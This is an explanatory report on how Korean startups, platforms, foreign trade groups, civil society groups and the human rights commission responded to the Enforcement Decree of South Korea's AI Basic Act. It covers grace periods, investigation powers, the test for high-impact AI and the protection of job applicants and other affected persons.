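# Industry, startup and civil society reactions to the Enforcement Decree of South Korea's AI Basic Act

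## What the decree decides and who responded to it

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of its articles concern industrial policy, such as research support, training data, data centres and help for startups. A shorter part requires businesses that supply AI to tell people when a service runs on certain kinds of AI, label what generative systems produce, and manage the risks of systems in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, describes it as the first AI law to apply one set of rules across all sectors and come fully into force. The European Union passed its own AI Act earlier but is phasing the duties in. The Korean law is also called the "Framework Act" in English.

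The Act leaves most of the detail to an Enforcement Decree, which the Ministry of Science and ICT (the science ministry) drafted in the autumn of 2025. Most of the objections were about the decree. Startups, internet platforms and foreign trade groups said the draft was vague and burdensome and left too little time to prepare. Civil society groups and the National Human Rights Commission thought it protected too few people and left too little to enforce.

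### How the Act and the lower texts fit together

*한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (양, 2025), an article on the Act and social security, explains that a framework law outlines the direction of industrial policy and regulation. Other texts have to make it workable.

The first of these is the presidential decree. A ministry drafts it, the State Council (South Korea's cabinet) deliberates on it, and the President signs it. Bills also go through the State Council under Article 89 of the constitution, according to the government's legislative manual, 법제처's *2026년도 법제업무편람* (2026). Unlike a bill, a decree doesn't need a vote in the National Assembly, so the science ministry can have the decree changed within months, provided the changes stay within what the Act delegates.

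Notices issued by the minister rank below the decree, followed by guidelines, which are not binding. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a law firm's account of the drafts, courts would make the final decision on whether a system falls under the stricter rules. The ministry drafted two notices, one on safety and one on the duties of businesses whose AI could seriously affect people. It also wrote five guidelines, which Shin & Kim's *The AI Basic Act and the Content Industry* (2026), from a Korean law firm, lists as covering transparency, safety, the test for high-impact AI, the duties that follow from it, and impact assessment.

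The statute leaves important details to the decree and the ministry's guideline. Article 32 applies to AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and the decree sets that threshold. Article 31 requires labels but leaves the method and the exceptions to the decree. Article 34 names five measures for high-impact AI. In the list that Park reproduces, the guideline divides these measures into 23 items and assigns each to developers, deployers or both.

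Article 34 requires the minister to publish the details of the five measures by notice, but in Park's translation the minister "may recommend" that businesses comply with them. Baker Botts describes the notice as turning the article into concrete, ongoing duties, which is stronger than the statute's wording.

The Act is thin partly because it was passed in haste. An earlier round of bills had lapsed with the previous National Assembly in 2024, and according to Park, the ministry put speed of enactment ahead of completeness. When the merged bill reached the Legislation and Judiciary Committee in December 2024, the chairman argued for passing it first and fixing the gaps by amendment. Park is a law professor who worked with the presidential AI strategy council, advised the ministry against the EU model in 2021 and has pressed for amendments since, so Park's claims about officials' motives call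 for some caution. The delegations are in the text of the Act and don't depend on Park's account.

### Which systems, and which businesses

High-impact AI has a two-part definition. The system must have the potential to affect human life, safety or basic rights significantly, and someone must be using it in one of the areas that Article 2 names. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, an English translation, gives ten:

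- energy supply
- drinking water production
- the provision of health care
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis in criminal investigations and arrests
- judgments with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loan screening
- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as eligibility for services
- the assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school

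An eleventh entry lets the decree add more.

The duties apply to "AI business operators", a category that covers developers and deployers. A developer develops and provides AI. A deployer offers a product or service built on a developer's AI; the Korean term literally means "AI-using business operator". The EU AI Act uses "deployer" for an organisation that uses AI in its own operations, and Park follows the EU usage, so the word can refer to different companies in different sources. Shin & Kim's examples of developers are OpenAI and Naver, the Korean search company behind the HyperCLOVA model. Their example of a deployer is Wrtn Technologies, whose writing service runs on AI models.

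A user is whoever receives the AI product or service, such as a consumer, a hospital or an employer. Shin & Kim note that a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora is also a user and has no duties under the Act. Affected persons are people AI helps make decisions about, whether or not they use it themselves. Park gives the example of hiring software that one company develops, a startup resells, and an employer buys and uses to screen an applicant. On the ministry's reading, the developer and the reseller are AI business operators, the employer is a user, and the applicant is an affected person.

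### The duties in Articles 31 to 36

- Article 31 requires AI business operators to tell users in advance that a product or service runs on high-impact or generative AI, to label generative output, and to make realistic synthetic sound, images and video clearly recognisable as AI-made.
- Article 32 requires operators of systems above the computing threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks over the system's whole life, to keep a system for responding to safety incidents, and to send the results to the ministry.
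- Article 33 requires operators to check beforehand whether their AI is high-impact, and lets them ask the minister to confirm the answer.
- Article 34 requires those who provide high-impact AI to manage risks, explain results as far as is technically feasible, protect users, assign human oversight and keep records.
- Article 35 asks providers of high-impact products and services to "endeavor" to assess the effect on people's basic rights, and has state bodies give priority to products that have gone through such an assessment.
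- Article 36 requires foreign operators above certain sizes, if they have no office in South Korea, to appoint a domestic agent.

Some of the decree's additions are procedural. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the announcement of the November draft, gave the ministry 30 days to answer a request under Article 33, with one possible 30-day extension. The draft also created work for high-impact operators by requiring them to post the main points of their Article 34 measures on their websites, excluding trade secrets, and to keep the documents for five years.

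Article 40 lets the ministry investigate and order a business to stop or correct a violation. Article 43 caps fines at 30 million won, about $20,000. *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists three grounds for a fine: failing to give users the advance notice, failing to appoint a domestic agent, and disobeying a stop or correction order. A business that neglects its risk management plan therefore risks a fine only if it disobeys a ministry order to correct the problem. Park points out that Article 35 carries no penalty. Fines are also subject to a grace period of at least one year.

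Several of the decree's article numbers changed between the November draft and the final text. The rules on notices and labels moved from Article 22 to Article 23, so a trade group's complaint about "Article 22" refers to what is now Article 23. The computing threshold moved from Article 23 to 24, the duties of high-impact operators from 26 to 27, and the domestic agent from 28 to 29. The Act's own numbering has not changed, and the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) still places these duties at Articles 31 to 36 after an amendment in January 2026.

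### From passage to the amended decree

The sequence below draws on Park, the ministry's November announcement and, for the President's signature, Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026).

- 26 December 2024: the National Assembly passes the Act.
- 21 January 2025: the government promulgates it, with a year to go before it takes effect.
- 8 September 2025: the ministry presents a first draft of the decree to the National AI Strategy Committee, the presidential council on AI policy.
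- 17 September 2025: the ministry releases the draft notices and guidelines and invites opinions on the whole package.
- 12 November to 22 December 2025: the formal comment period on the decree runs for 40 days.
- 21 January 2026: the President signs the decree.
- 22 January 2026: the Act and the decree take effect.
- 21 July 2026: an amended decree takes effect, together with the remaining parts of an amended Act.

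Lee (2026) recounts in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the ministry planned to publish a draft decree by the end of June 2025 but missed that date by more than two months. In September it still expected to finish by the end of the year. An official told Asia Business Daily (*AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*) that a task force of more than 80 outside experts had worked on the texts and that the ministry had gathered opinions at 74 meetings. Still, businesses had the signed decree for one day before it took effect, and the ministry was taking comments on the notices and guidelines until that same day.

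The July 2026 amendment arose separately, from a first set of changes to the Act that the National Assembly passed on 30 December 2025, before the Act was in force. Some of those changes needed a decree of their own. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes the draft that the ministry published in May. Under the amended Act, public bodies must give AI products and services priority consideration when they buy. The decree defines qualifying products as those that the statutory AI industry association confirms as using AI, and any that the ministry adds by notice. The decree also widens the "AI-vulnerable" groups whose views policymakers must take into account. Alongside disabled people, people aged 65 or over and welfare recipients, the draft named job seekers, women returning after a career break, farmers and fishers, and employees of small firms outside the capital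 region. The draft also covers help with the cost of AI services, a state-backed venture fund and the founding of AI research institutes.

None of this changes a disputed duty. The draft's new provisions are in Articles 2 and 15 to 16 of the decree, outside Articles 23 to 29, and MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) lists the same subjects and no others in its summary of the approved text. The one indirect link is Article 35 of the amended Act, which requires impact assessments to reflect the characteristics of AI-vulnerable people. A wider definition of that group should widen what a careful assessment examines, although the duty is still only to try to conduct one.

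안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine National Assembly bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, several of them on labelling or the scope of high-impact AI. In October, 이 (2026), in *과기부, AI기본법 개정안 통과…데이터 연계·개방 의무화*, reported a further amendment on the sharing of training data.

### Who responded

Seven respondents recur in the dispute, five from business and two from the side of rights.

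- Startup Alliance is a startup support organisation. Its main contribution was a survey of 101 South Korean AI startups, which it published in December 2025.
- Korea Startup Forum is an association of startups and a separate body from Startup Alliance.
- The Korea Internet Corporations Association represents internet companies, Naver and Kakao among them. These are large businesses at home: Park puts Naver's share of the search market at 63 percent in 2025 and Kakao's share of mobile messaging at 97 percent.
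- The Business Software Alliance (BSA) speaks for the global software industry. Park names Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services among the companies it represents. BSA wrote to the ministry in October 2025 and again on the last day of the formal comment period, in *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 시행령(안)에 관한 의견서* (2025).
- The Computer and Communications Industry Association is a US trade group for technology companies. CCIA (2025) commented in October on the first draft of the decree and on what it described as a 400-page set of guidelines.
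- The civil society coalition consists of Minbyun, an association of progressive lawyers, with the Institute for Digital Rights, the Digital Justice Network and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy. The four issued a joint statement on the draft texts in September 2025 and another the day after the Act took effect.
- The National Human Rights Commission is a state body that advises the government and the National Assembly on human rights. It sent the ministry recommendations on the decree in December 2025. Park says its positions largely echoed those of the civil society groups.

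None of the seven mainly represents the hospitals, banks and employers that buy AI systems, although these are the businesses that the ministry classifies as users in its guidelines.

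## Whether to delay the duties, the fines or neither

Businesses asked for more time before there was a decree. On 25 February 2025, five weeks after the government promulgated the Act, the chairman of the Korea Internet Corporations Association told a National Assembly committee that the measures supporting industry should start first and the regulatory articles should follow in stages, with a grace period of two or three years. According to Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*, the chairman reasoned that South Korea would be the first country to apply such a law in full, and that starting with the regulation could burden the whole industry.

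In April, Hwang Jung-a of the Democratic Party and other lawmakers proposed a bill that would have delayed Articles 31 to 35 for three years, until January 2029, according to MLex's *Lawmakers propose delaying regulation measures in South Korea AI law* (2025). The bill left out Article 36, so large foreign businesses would still have had to appoint a domestic agent in 2026. Hwang argued that premature regulation could make the country lose its chance of becoming an AI power.

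The National Assembly did not pass the bill in time, and all the articles took effect on 22 January 2026. Two weeks earlier, Hwang hosted a roundtable with Startup Alliance and no longer mentioned a three-year delay. Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act* reports that Hwang acknowledged the remaining concerns and promised to listen to businesses and make improvements after the Act took effect.

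Foreign trade groups joined the calls for delay once they had seen a draft. In October 2025 CCIA asked the ministry to announce a moratorium on enforcement for at least six months, preferably a year. It expected the final decree and guidelines no earlier than December, which would leave businesses a few weeks to write procedures, train staff and build the technical features into their products. On 22 December BSA went further and asked for Articles 31 to 36 themselves to be suspended, without saying for how long.

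The ministry can decide on its own not to collect fines, but it can't suspend duties that the Act imposes. The suspension BSA requested would therefore have needed a vote in the National Assembly a month before the Act took effect.

### The survey of 101 startups

The most quoted evidence for a delay is a Startup Alliance survey published on 3 December 2025. According to Asia Business Daily's *98% of AI Startups "Unprepared for AI Basic Act"*, 48.5 percent of the firms surveyed did not know the details of the Act and had not prepared, another 48.5 percent knew about it but had not prepared enough, and 2 percent had a plan and were carrying it out.

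The headline figure of 98 percent doesn't quite match these answers. Of the 101 firms in the sample, 49 (48.5 percent) fall into each of the two unprepared groups, which makes 98 firms, or 97 percent. Two more firms (2 percent) have a plan, which leaves one unaccounted for. The total reaches 98 percent only if that firm is counted with the unprepared.

Asia Business Daily gives no dates or selection method. An earlier Startup Alliance report, 이지영 (2025), *스타트업이 기대하는 AI 정책 방향*, also covers 101 AI startups. Its online questionnaire ran from 10 to 19 September 2025 through the business networking platform Remember. Any startup that develops or provides products or services using AI qualified. Respondents ranged from 17 seed-stage firms, with less than 500 million won in funding, to 19 firms with 20 billion won or more. The December results may come from the same firms, since the number matches.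 If they also come from the same questionnaire, most of the answers may predate 17 September, when the ministry released its draft notices and guidelines.

Two of the 101 firms in Startup Alliance's figures were prepared. If the firms were a random sample, the true share of prepared firms would be below about 7 percent, so sampling error is not the main problem. It's harder to say why the others were unprepared. Some may have had no duties under the Act, and some may have been sensibly waiting for a final decree. Others hadn't read the Act, and more time would help them only if somebody told them about the law. Startup Alliance was also campaigning for changes to the decree when it published the figures.

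In the same survey, 27.7 percent of firms chose certification of reliability and safety as the provision that restricted companies most, followed by transparency about datasets (23.8 percent), the designation and verification of high-risk AI (17.8 percent) and the labelling of generative output (15.8 percent). Just over half the firms therefore chose certification or dataset transparency, neither of which is a separate duty in Articles 31 to 36. Certification is in Article 30, which neither Hwang's bill nor BSA's request would have postponed. The firms may have misunderstood the Act, or the questionnaire may have grouped its provisions loosely. Either way, it's difficult to read the survey as support for suspending particular articles.

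Firms explaining the burden complained most often about unclear standards. Asia Business Daily's *Does This Qualify as High-Impact AI?* describes a case consistent with this. The only policy employee at a startup raising its Series B round had 420 pages of lower rules and guidelines to go through, and could do almost nothing else. The employee still considered the company better off than others because it at least had someone for the job.

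The Korea Startup Forum made a similar point but did not ask for a delay. At the January roundtable, its executive director, Choi Jiyeong, said startups often lack the people and money to respond to new regulation. Choi asked for clear standards and interpretations, reasonable systems, and support that lowers the cost of compliance. A delay would give the ministry time to provide these, but the ministry could also do so while the Act was in force, which is roughly what it chose.

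### A complaint in March 2026

Suppose a startup sells an image generator, and in March 2026 a competitor complains to the ministry that the startup's images carry no AI label. The duties have applied for two months and the fine grace period is running. On BSA's reading of Article 40, the ministry can still

- demand documents from the startup
- send officials to its offices to examine records
- order it to correct the violation.

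The ministry doesn't impose a fine, even if the startup ignores the order. But the order stands and could lead to a fine after the grace period ends.

If the duties were suspended, the startup would not have to label anything until the new date. The competitor would have no breach to report, and the ministry would have nothing to investigate or correct.

BSA lists three sets of duties that can trigger an investigation under Article 40: the labelling rules in Article 31, the safety duties in Article 32 and the high-impact duties in Article 34. The list doesn't include the duty to tell users in advance that a service runs on AI, although the Act allows a fine for neglecting it. If BSA's list is complete, a startup that doesn't give this notice risks neither a fine nor an Article 40 investigation during the grace period.

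In a 2025 policy paper on the subordinate rules, quoted by BSA, the ministry said it wanted to limit early confusion and give businesses enough time to prepare. It said the grace period would have practically the same effect as suspending the regulation. BSA disagreed, arguing that a business under investigation has to spend time on it, hand over sensitive information and worry about its reputation, whether or not a fine follows. BSA also thought it unreasonable to hold businesses responsible for duties that the government had not yet clearly defined.

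BSA has the stronger legal argument. Fines are capped at 30 million won, so they were never the largest cost for most businesses. The ministry's claim could still hold in practice if the ministry rarely investigates, but businesses can't plan around its restraint as they could around a date in the Act. Startup Alliance's December recommendations similarly warned that merely deferring investigations or keeping fines small would not remove the regulatory risk.

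### When the ministry may inspect

Concern about investigations predates the decree. At the February 2025 hearing, the internet association's chairman noted that the ministry had promised to keep the use of its powers to a minimum, and asked for care with businesses' rights. One fear was that competitors would file false reports. That spring, a Startup Alliance report listed unclear grounds for investigation among its five main issues, according to Asia Business Daily's *Startup Alliance Publishes Report on Key Issues of AI Basic Act*.

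Article 31 of the draft decree (not Article 31 of the Act, which covers labelling) offered some protection. The ministry could decline to investigate if it already had enough evidence or judged that a complaint had an improper purpose, such as private gain or obstructing official work.

BSA found this too loose. It asked for criteria for what counts as an improper purpose and a way to appeal. It also wanted the ministry to investigate only when it had reasonable grounds to believe that a violation had occurred, rather than on a complaint alone, and wanted officials to get a court's permission before entering a company's premises. BSA was concerned that businesses with data centres and laboratories in South Korea might invest less if any complaint could open those sites to inspection.

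The National Human Rights Commission, by contrast, asked the ministry to delete the same exceptions because the Act had not authorised the decree to create any.

The commission's position looks stronger if the complaint comes from someone other than a competitor. A job applicant rejected by a screening system also has a private interest in complaining, and under the draft the ministry might have to decide whether that interest made the complaint improper. The applicant would also struggle to show BSA's "reasonable grounds", since the companies that built or sold the system hold the records that could show a violation. Requiring court approval is easier to defend, at least for searches of premises, because the ministry could still request documents after a credible complaint. But it would slow urgent cases and probably require a change to Article 40 itself.

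### The case for penalties from the start

Civil society groups thought the government had already given businesses too much. In December 2025, unions, consumer bodies and rights organisations argued in *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations* that the draft decree relaxed the responsibilities of industry and public bodies beyond what the Act allowed. They also complained about an explanatory session that the ministry held on 24 December, two days after comments closed. They suspected it was mainly for industry, although they did not know what was discussed there.

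The groups' statement concerns the content of the decree and doesn't address the grace period for fines, but its reasoning applies to fines too. The groups pointed out that AI is already spreading into decisions about work, education, welfare and policing. If a system wrongly rejects applicants in 2026, a fine that only becomes available a year later gives the company little reason to check the system beforehand. The people affected have not agreed to bear this risk while companies learn the rules, and many won't know that AI played a part.

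The Act also has few other means of enforcement. Without the fine, a company that ignores a correction order faces no immediate consequence except perhaps damage to its reputation.

Businesses reply that it's unfair to punish someone for breaking a rule that nobody can explain. This is a good argument where the Act is unclear, as in its definition of high-impact AI, but a weaker one for the duty to appoint a domestic agent, since a company knows whether it has an office in South Korea. The ministry could have postponed fines only for duties whose meaning it had yet to settle, and started collecting the other fines in January 2026. That would have met the fairness objection while keeping some pressure on companies. It would have done less for startups with no legal staff, which need time to comply even with clear rules.

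### What the EU delayed

BSA noted in its December letter that the European Commission had just proposed postponing the EU AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Korea Times (2025) attributed the expected delays to pressure from businesses and growing global competition.

The EU has since postponed its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027, according to *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, a lawyer's column (이, 2026). It kept 2 August 2026 as the start date for transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot and marking AI-generated content. 이 and 남 (2026) report in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수"* that the EU's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose AI models and penalise violations took effect the same month.

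A company that sells hiring software in both markets has had duties in South Korea since January 2026, with no fines for now, but will have no duties under the EU's high-risk rules until the end of 2027. The EU delayed the duties themselves for high-risk systems, as BSA wanted South Korea to do. It did not do the same for labelling, and BSA's request to suspend all of Articles 31 to 36 went well beyond the EU's delay. The EU's example supports delaying Articles 33 to 35 at most.

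### The first year

The ministry has used the year mainly to answer questions. Its support desk had received 461 online enquiries by September 2026, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026). Of these, 212 were about transparency and 117 were about whether a system counts as high-impact, together making up 71 percent of the total. The enquiries show that businesses are trying to comply, which is what the grace period was for, but also that the two subjects businesses called unclear in 2025 were still unclear to many of them eight months after the Act took effect.

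In October, Costa, who heads AI policy for Asia-Pacific at Amazon Web Services (AWS), told a Seoul conference that South Korea had focused its first year more on guidance than enforcement. Costa called this "the right order" because it gave businesses and the government time to make the duties workable. Costa added that AWS often recommends South Korea as a lesson for countries writing their own AI frameworks, as 김 (2026) reports in *"같은 AI도 나라 바뀌면 다시 만들어야"…AWS가 짚은 규제 장벽*.

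AWS is a member of BSA, which had told the ministry ten months earlier that a fine grace period was not enough. The two positions are compatible, since a company can prefer a suspension and still be content with a lenient first year, and a trade group's letter need not match each member's view. Costa was also speaking at a Korean industry event, where some praise for the hosts is normal, and mainly criticized the cost of adapting one service to many countries' rules. Still, the remarks are some evidence that the year went better for large companies than BSA had feared. They are weak evidence about startups, which can't spread the cost of compliance over a global business. Startup Alliance included AI regulation among 12 issues it wanted lawmakers to raise in the autumn 2026 parliamentary audit, according to Money Today's *From AI to entrepreneurial second chances... 12 startup issues* (2026).

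Lawmakers seem to have lost interest in postponing the duties. The amendment bills that 안 described in August would add duties, narrow them or divide them differently, without changing any dates.

The ministry can extend the grace period for fines without legislation. It promised at least one year, so fines could begin on 22 January 2027, and there is no sign yet of a decision to wait longer. The ministry is also revising its guidelines on high-impact AI, aiming for January 2027 but allowing itself until the middle of the year, according to Seoul Shinmun's *"AI 늦출 여유 없다"…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). If the revision takes that long and the grace period ends on the earliest date, businesses could face fines for several months before they see the new criteria.

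## Which AI systems count as high-impact, and who is protected

The ministry is now revising the criteria for high-impact AI. Businesses say they can't tell from the criteria whether their products qualify. Civil society groups say the category leaves out harmful uses of AI, and that the duties attached to it do little for the people whom AI assesses.

### How the test works

Under the ministry's guideline, a company applies the Act's two-part definition by first checking whether the system's use falls within one of the areas in Article 2. It then considers how far the risk extends, how serious and frequent it is, what would happen if the system malfunctioned, and how much a person actually intervenes.

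Lawyer Lee Geun-woo explains in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026) that the first step depends on what the AI does, whatever the company's industry. A car-parts maker that screens job applicants with AI, for example, is using it for hiring. At the second step, a program that corrects typing errors in applications is unlikely to be high-impact, but one that scores and ranks applicants probably is, because it effectively decides whom the company rejects. This wouldn't change if a manager signed off on the result but simply copied the ranking.

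Other cases are harder to classify because Article 2 mentions hiring and loan screening only as examples of judgments with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations. Lee Geun-woo thinks promotion decisions and insurance underwriting could fall under the same entry. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at another Korean firm, told a Seoul seminar in November 2026 that it was unclear whether the entry covered insurance pricing or automated investing, according to ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가* (2026).

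The guideline exempts AI used as a research tool. Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (2026) reports that the Federation of Korean Industries, a business lobby, said in October that it was hard to tell whether this exemption covers software that searches for drug candidates or predicts toxicity.

### Asking the ministry

CCIA set out the confirmation procedure in its comments on Article 24 of the draft decree, which the later renumbering made Article 25.

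1. The company carries out its own review, as Article 33 of the Act requires.
2. If the company is still unsure, it may send the ministry a request.
3. The ministry considers the area of use, the severity and frequency of the risks, the company's own review and any advice from an expert committee. It has 30 days to answer and can take another 30.
4. A company that disagrees has 10 days to ask for a re-examination. This time the ministry must consult the expert committee, and it has 30 days to answer.

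A company that goes through every step could wait 90 days for the ministry, or 100 if it also takes the full 10 days to prepare its objection. The procedure in force has the same outline. In August 2026 Lee Geun-woo explained that companies submit a request online with summaries of the product and its training data, and that the ministry can extend its reply period. Lee advised companies to allow for this in their launch schedules. A company that decides its system is not high-impact should also record why, since otherwise it can't prove that it did the review.

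Businesses don't have to repeat some of the required measures if they already take equivalent ones under another law. The draft decree listed these equivalents in an appendix. In the final decree, the appendix's provisions on digital medical devices took effect on 24 January 2026, two days after the rest, according to Digital Policy Alert.

### What businesses found unclear

The complaint about vagueness predates the decree. In February 2025 the Korean AI Law Society set up a committee of 65 experts under Choi Kyoung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, to study amendments to the Act. Asia Economy's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"... 65 Experts Unite* reported in March that companies were struggling to develop AI to vague standards, and named "high-impact AI" as one of the problem terms. A senior ministry official replied that the society was trying to define "high-impact"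 clearly, and that the ministry would also listen to industry and civic groups.

Ten months later, startups without legal staff were going to law firms for an answer. The ministry had released its guidelines the day before the Act took effect, and Asia Business Daily reported that complying could mean rewriting notices, working out which functions of a service the rules covered, and setting up internal checks. Jung Jooyeon of Startup Alliance said startups were increasingly treating their technology as high-impact from the development stage, so that the Act wouldn't put them out of business later. Some were reluctant to use the ministry's support desk because they would have to give the government internal documents and technical material.

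These accounts leave out company names, and it's hard to judge from them how common the problem was. Startups are also sometimes right to be cautious. One whose software ranks job applicants, for example, should act as if that software were high-impact. But the same precautions are a needless burden for a startup that makes a spelling corrector and takes them because it can't afford a lawyer's opinion.

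CCIA proposed three changes to the draft. First, a system would be high-impact only if its provider intended it for a listed area. CCIA was worried about general-purpose models, which customers can use for almost anything. Second, the ministry would decide faster, for example within 15 days, on systems that are clearly unlikely to be high-impact. Third, a company that launched while waiting for the ministry's decision would not be liable for having neglected the high-impact duties before that decision, if it had reasonably judged that its system was not high-impact.

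The good-faith protection is the easiest to accept, because it would end once the ministry replied and a company could rely on it only with a proper written review. The intended-use test is riskier. If an employer used a general chatbot to rank applicants, but the provider never meant it for hiring, the provider would have no high-impact duties under CCIA's test. On the ministry's reading, the employer would have none either, because it is only a user.

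### Dividing the work between developers and deployers

CCIA and BSA complained that the draft didn't separate the duties of developers from those of deployers. CCIA wanted deployers to be mainly responsible for managing risks, publishing the measures they take and assessing effects on basic rights, since they know where the system will operate. Developers would make reasonable efforts to supply technical information. CCIA also asked the ministry to treat a deployer as the developer if it substantially modifies a general-purpose system for a high-impact purpose that the original developer didn't intend.

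BSA wanted the high-impact duties to apply to AI systems, not to the models inside them. The same language model can power both a translation service and a hiring tool, but only the hiring tool is likely to put anyone's rights at risk.

BSA's most specific objection was to Article 26(3) of the draft decree. This provision would treat a deployer as having complied with Article 34 if the system's developer had already carried out "all or some" of that article's first three measures (risk management, explanation and user protection) and the deployer didn't significantly change the system's functions. According to the ministry's guideline, the aim was to save deployers from repeating the developer's work.

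BSA asked the ministry to delete the paragraph for two reasons. First, deployers nearly always configure or fine-tune a system, and the draft didn't make clear when this becomes a significant change that gives them a developer's duties. Second, the paragraph suggested that deployers could skip work that only they can do, such as having staff oversee the system in use.

The wording supports BSA's second point. Article 34 has five measures, and if a developer carried out only one of the first three, the deployer would count as having done all five, including human oversight, which the developer can't provide from a distance.

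Min's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* criticized the same rule for exempting too many businesses. But CCIA kept the rule in its own proposed wording, even though it wanted deployers to have the main responsibility.

### What civil society groups asked for

In April 2025, five months before the ministry released a draft, civil society groups sent the ministry a joint submission. According to MLex's *Enhance safeguards in AI law decrees, South Korea civil society groups demand* (2025), they demanded that it widen the range of high-impact systems, add safeguards against AI risks, and include people they recommended in the drafting process.

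The draft added no areas to the Act's list of high-impact areas. *S. Korea* (Lee, 2025) describes robot dogs that Hyundai Steel had sent to patrol its Dangjin plant. Critics saw them as a way to monitor workers, but such systems were unlikely to count as high-impact because the guidelines generally left out surveillance that doesn't directly endanger life or physical safety. That exclusion is hard to reconcile with Article 2, which also protects basic rights. Oh Byung-il of the Digital Justice Network criticized the Act more broadly for banning no uses of AI, while the EU prohibits some, such as emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

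The National Human Rights Commission issued its opinion on 21 December 2025. In the summary given by *The government must accept the National Human Rights Commission of Korea's recommendations*, it asked the ministry to

- define the high-impact areas in the decree, and include at least the systems that other countries ban, such as emotion recognition at work and school
- add protection for affected persons, such as job applicants, patients and loan applicants, to the duties of high-impact operators
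- narrow the exemption for defence and national security, and have the National AI Strategy Committee deliberate on exemptions instead of leaving them to the heads of the intelligence service, defence ministry and police
- lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations
- make operators keep their documents for ten years instead of five, and turn the duty to "make efforts to cooperate" into a binding one
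- require impact assessments to check a system's intended purpose, repeat them before major changes, and let public bodies request the related documents
- delete the exceptions to investigations
- appoint human rights experts to the strategy committee, and involve them in impact assessments and guidelines.

A coalition backed all eight points on 29 December. The signatories included the labour bodies KPTU and the National Health Insurance Workers' Union, and the consumer organisations Consumers Union of Korea and the Citizen's Mediation Center of Seoul YMCA. The Digital Justice Network, the Institute for Digital Rights, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, the Digital Information Committee of Minbyun and the Democratic Legal Studies Association also signed. The others were Korean House for International Solidarity, Cultural Action, Media Christian Solidarity, the human rights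 education centres Deul and ONDA, and the Joint Committee for Freedom of Expression and Against Media Repression.

The ministry could have met some of these demands easily, because the Act lets the decree add high-impact areas and the decree itself set the five-year period for keeping documents. Protecting affected persons is legally harder. The commission argued that the Act hadn't authorised the exceptions to investigations, and the ministry could have made the same objection to a decree that gave employers or hospitals duties missing from the Act.

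### A rejected job applicant

Suppose a developer sells a hiring tool directly to an employer. The tool gives an applicant a low score, and the employer rejects the applicant. The ministry interprets the Act as applying to them as follows.

| | Role under the Act | Duties and rights |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | AI business operator | Must check whether the tool is high-impact, tell the employer that it runs on AI and carry out the Article 34 measures, and should try to assess its effect on basic rights |
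| Employer | User | Receives the notice and the protection due to users, and owes the applicant nothing under the Act |
| Applicant | Affected person | Has no set procedure for getting an explanation or challenging the result |

Chang Yeo-kyung, executive director of the Institute for Digital Rights, considers the Act's treatment of employers that use AI its biggest flaw. In a January 2026 interview (Kim, 2026, *The Rights of the "Affected person"*), Chang said the ministry's rules make companies along the supply chain responsible, but not the hospital or employer that uses the system. EU law, by contrast, requires these organisations to explain and document their use of it. Chang described a public body that had used an AI hiring program and, when asked why it had rejected an applicant, could only answer that another company had supplied the program and that the program had given the applicant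 a B.

The Act recognises affected persons. Chang said in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI Governance and Information Rights. (Part 2)* that campaigners helped get the concept into the law, along with the idea that affected persons should receive explanations. But the Act doesn't set out a procedure for getting an explanation.

The trade groups see a different fault in this example, which is that the developer has to manage the tool's risks without knowing how much weight the employer gives its scores. CCIA proposed moving duties to deployers by applying the decree's rules on advance notice, publication and record-keeping to them alone. This wouldn't help here because there is no deployer when a developer sells directly to an employer. Nobody would have to follow those rules, although the Act itself would still bind the developer.

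An employer that builds its own tool may have even fewer duties. Kang described a bank that screens loan applications with AI it developed itself. Because the bank gives customers loans and uses the AI only internally, it could argue that it doesn't "provide" AI, is neither a developer nor a deployer, and so needn't tell applicants about the AI. Kang didn't say this reading was correct, but wanted the rules to exclude it, because people who don't know that AI assessed them can't contest the result.

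양 points to some protection for applicants in Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, which gives people rights over fully automated decisions. The article may not apply, however, if an employer's staff look at the score before rejecting someone.

The ministry's position makes sense for technical duties, since an employer that buys a hiring tool can't document how the developer trained it. But the employer knows that it used the tool and how far it relied on its score. It could tell applicants this and have a person reconsider disputed rejections without taking on the developer's work.

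### What the ministry kept

The final rules left most of these complaints unresolved. The list of high-impact areas had not grown by August 2026, when Lee Geun-woo counted ten. Operators of high-impact AI must still publish their measures online. CCIA had asked the ministry to drop or cut back this requirement because it isn't in the Act. Developers still only have to try to cooperate when a deployer asks for information, as Busan Ilbo reported in October.

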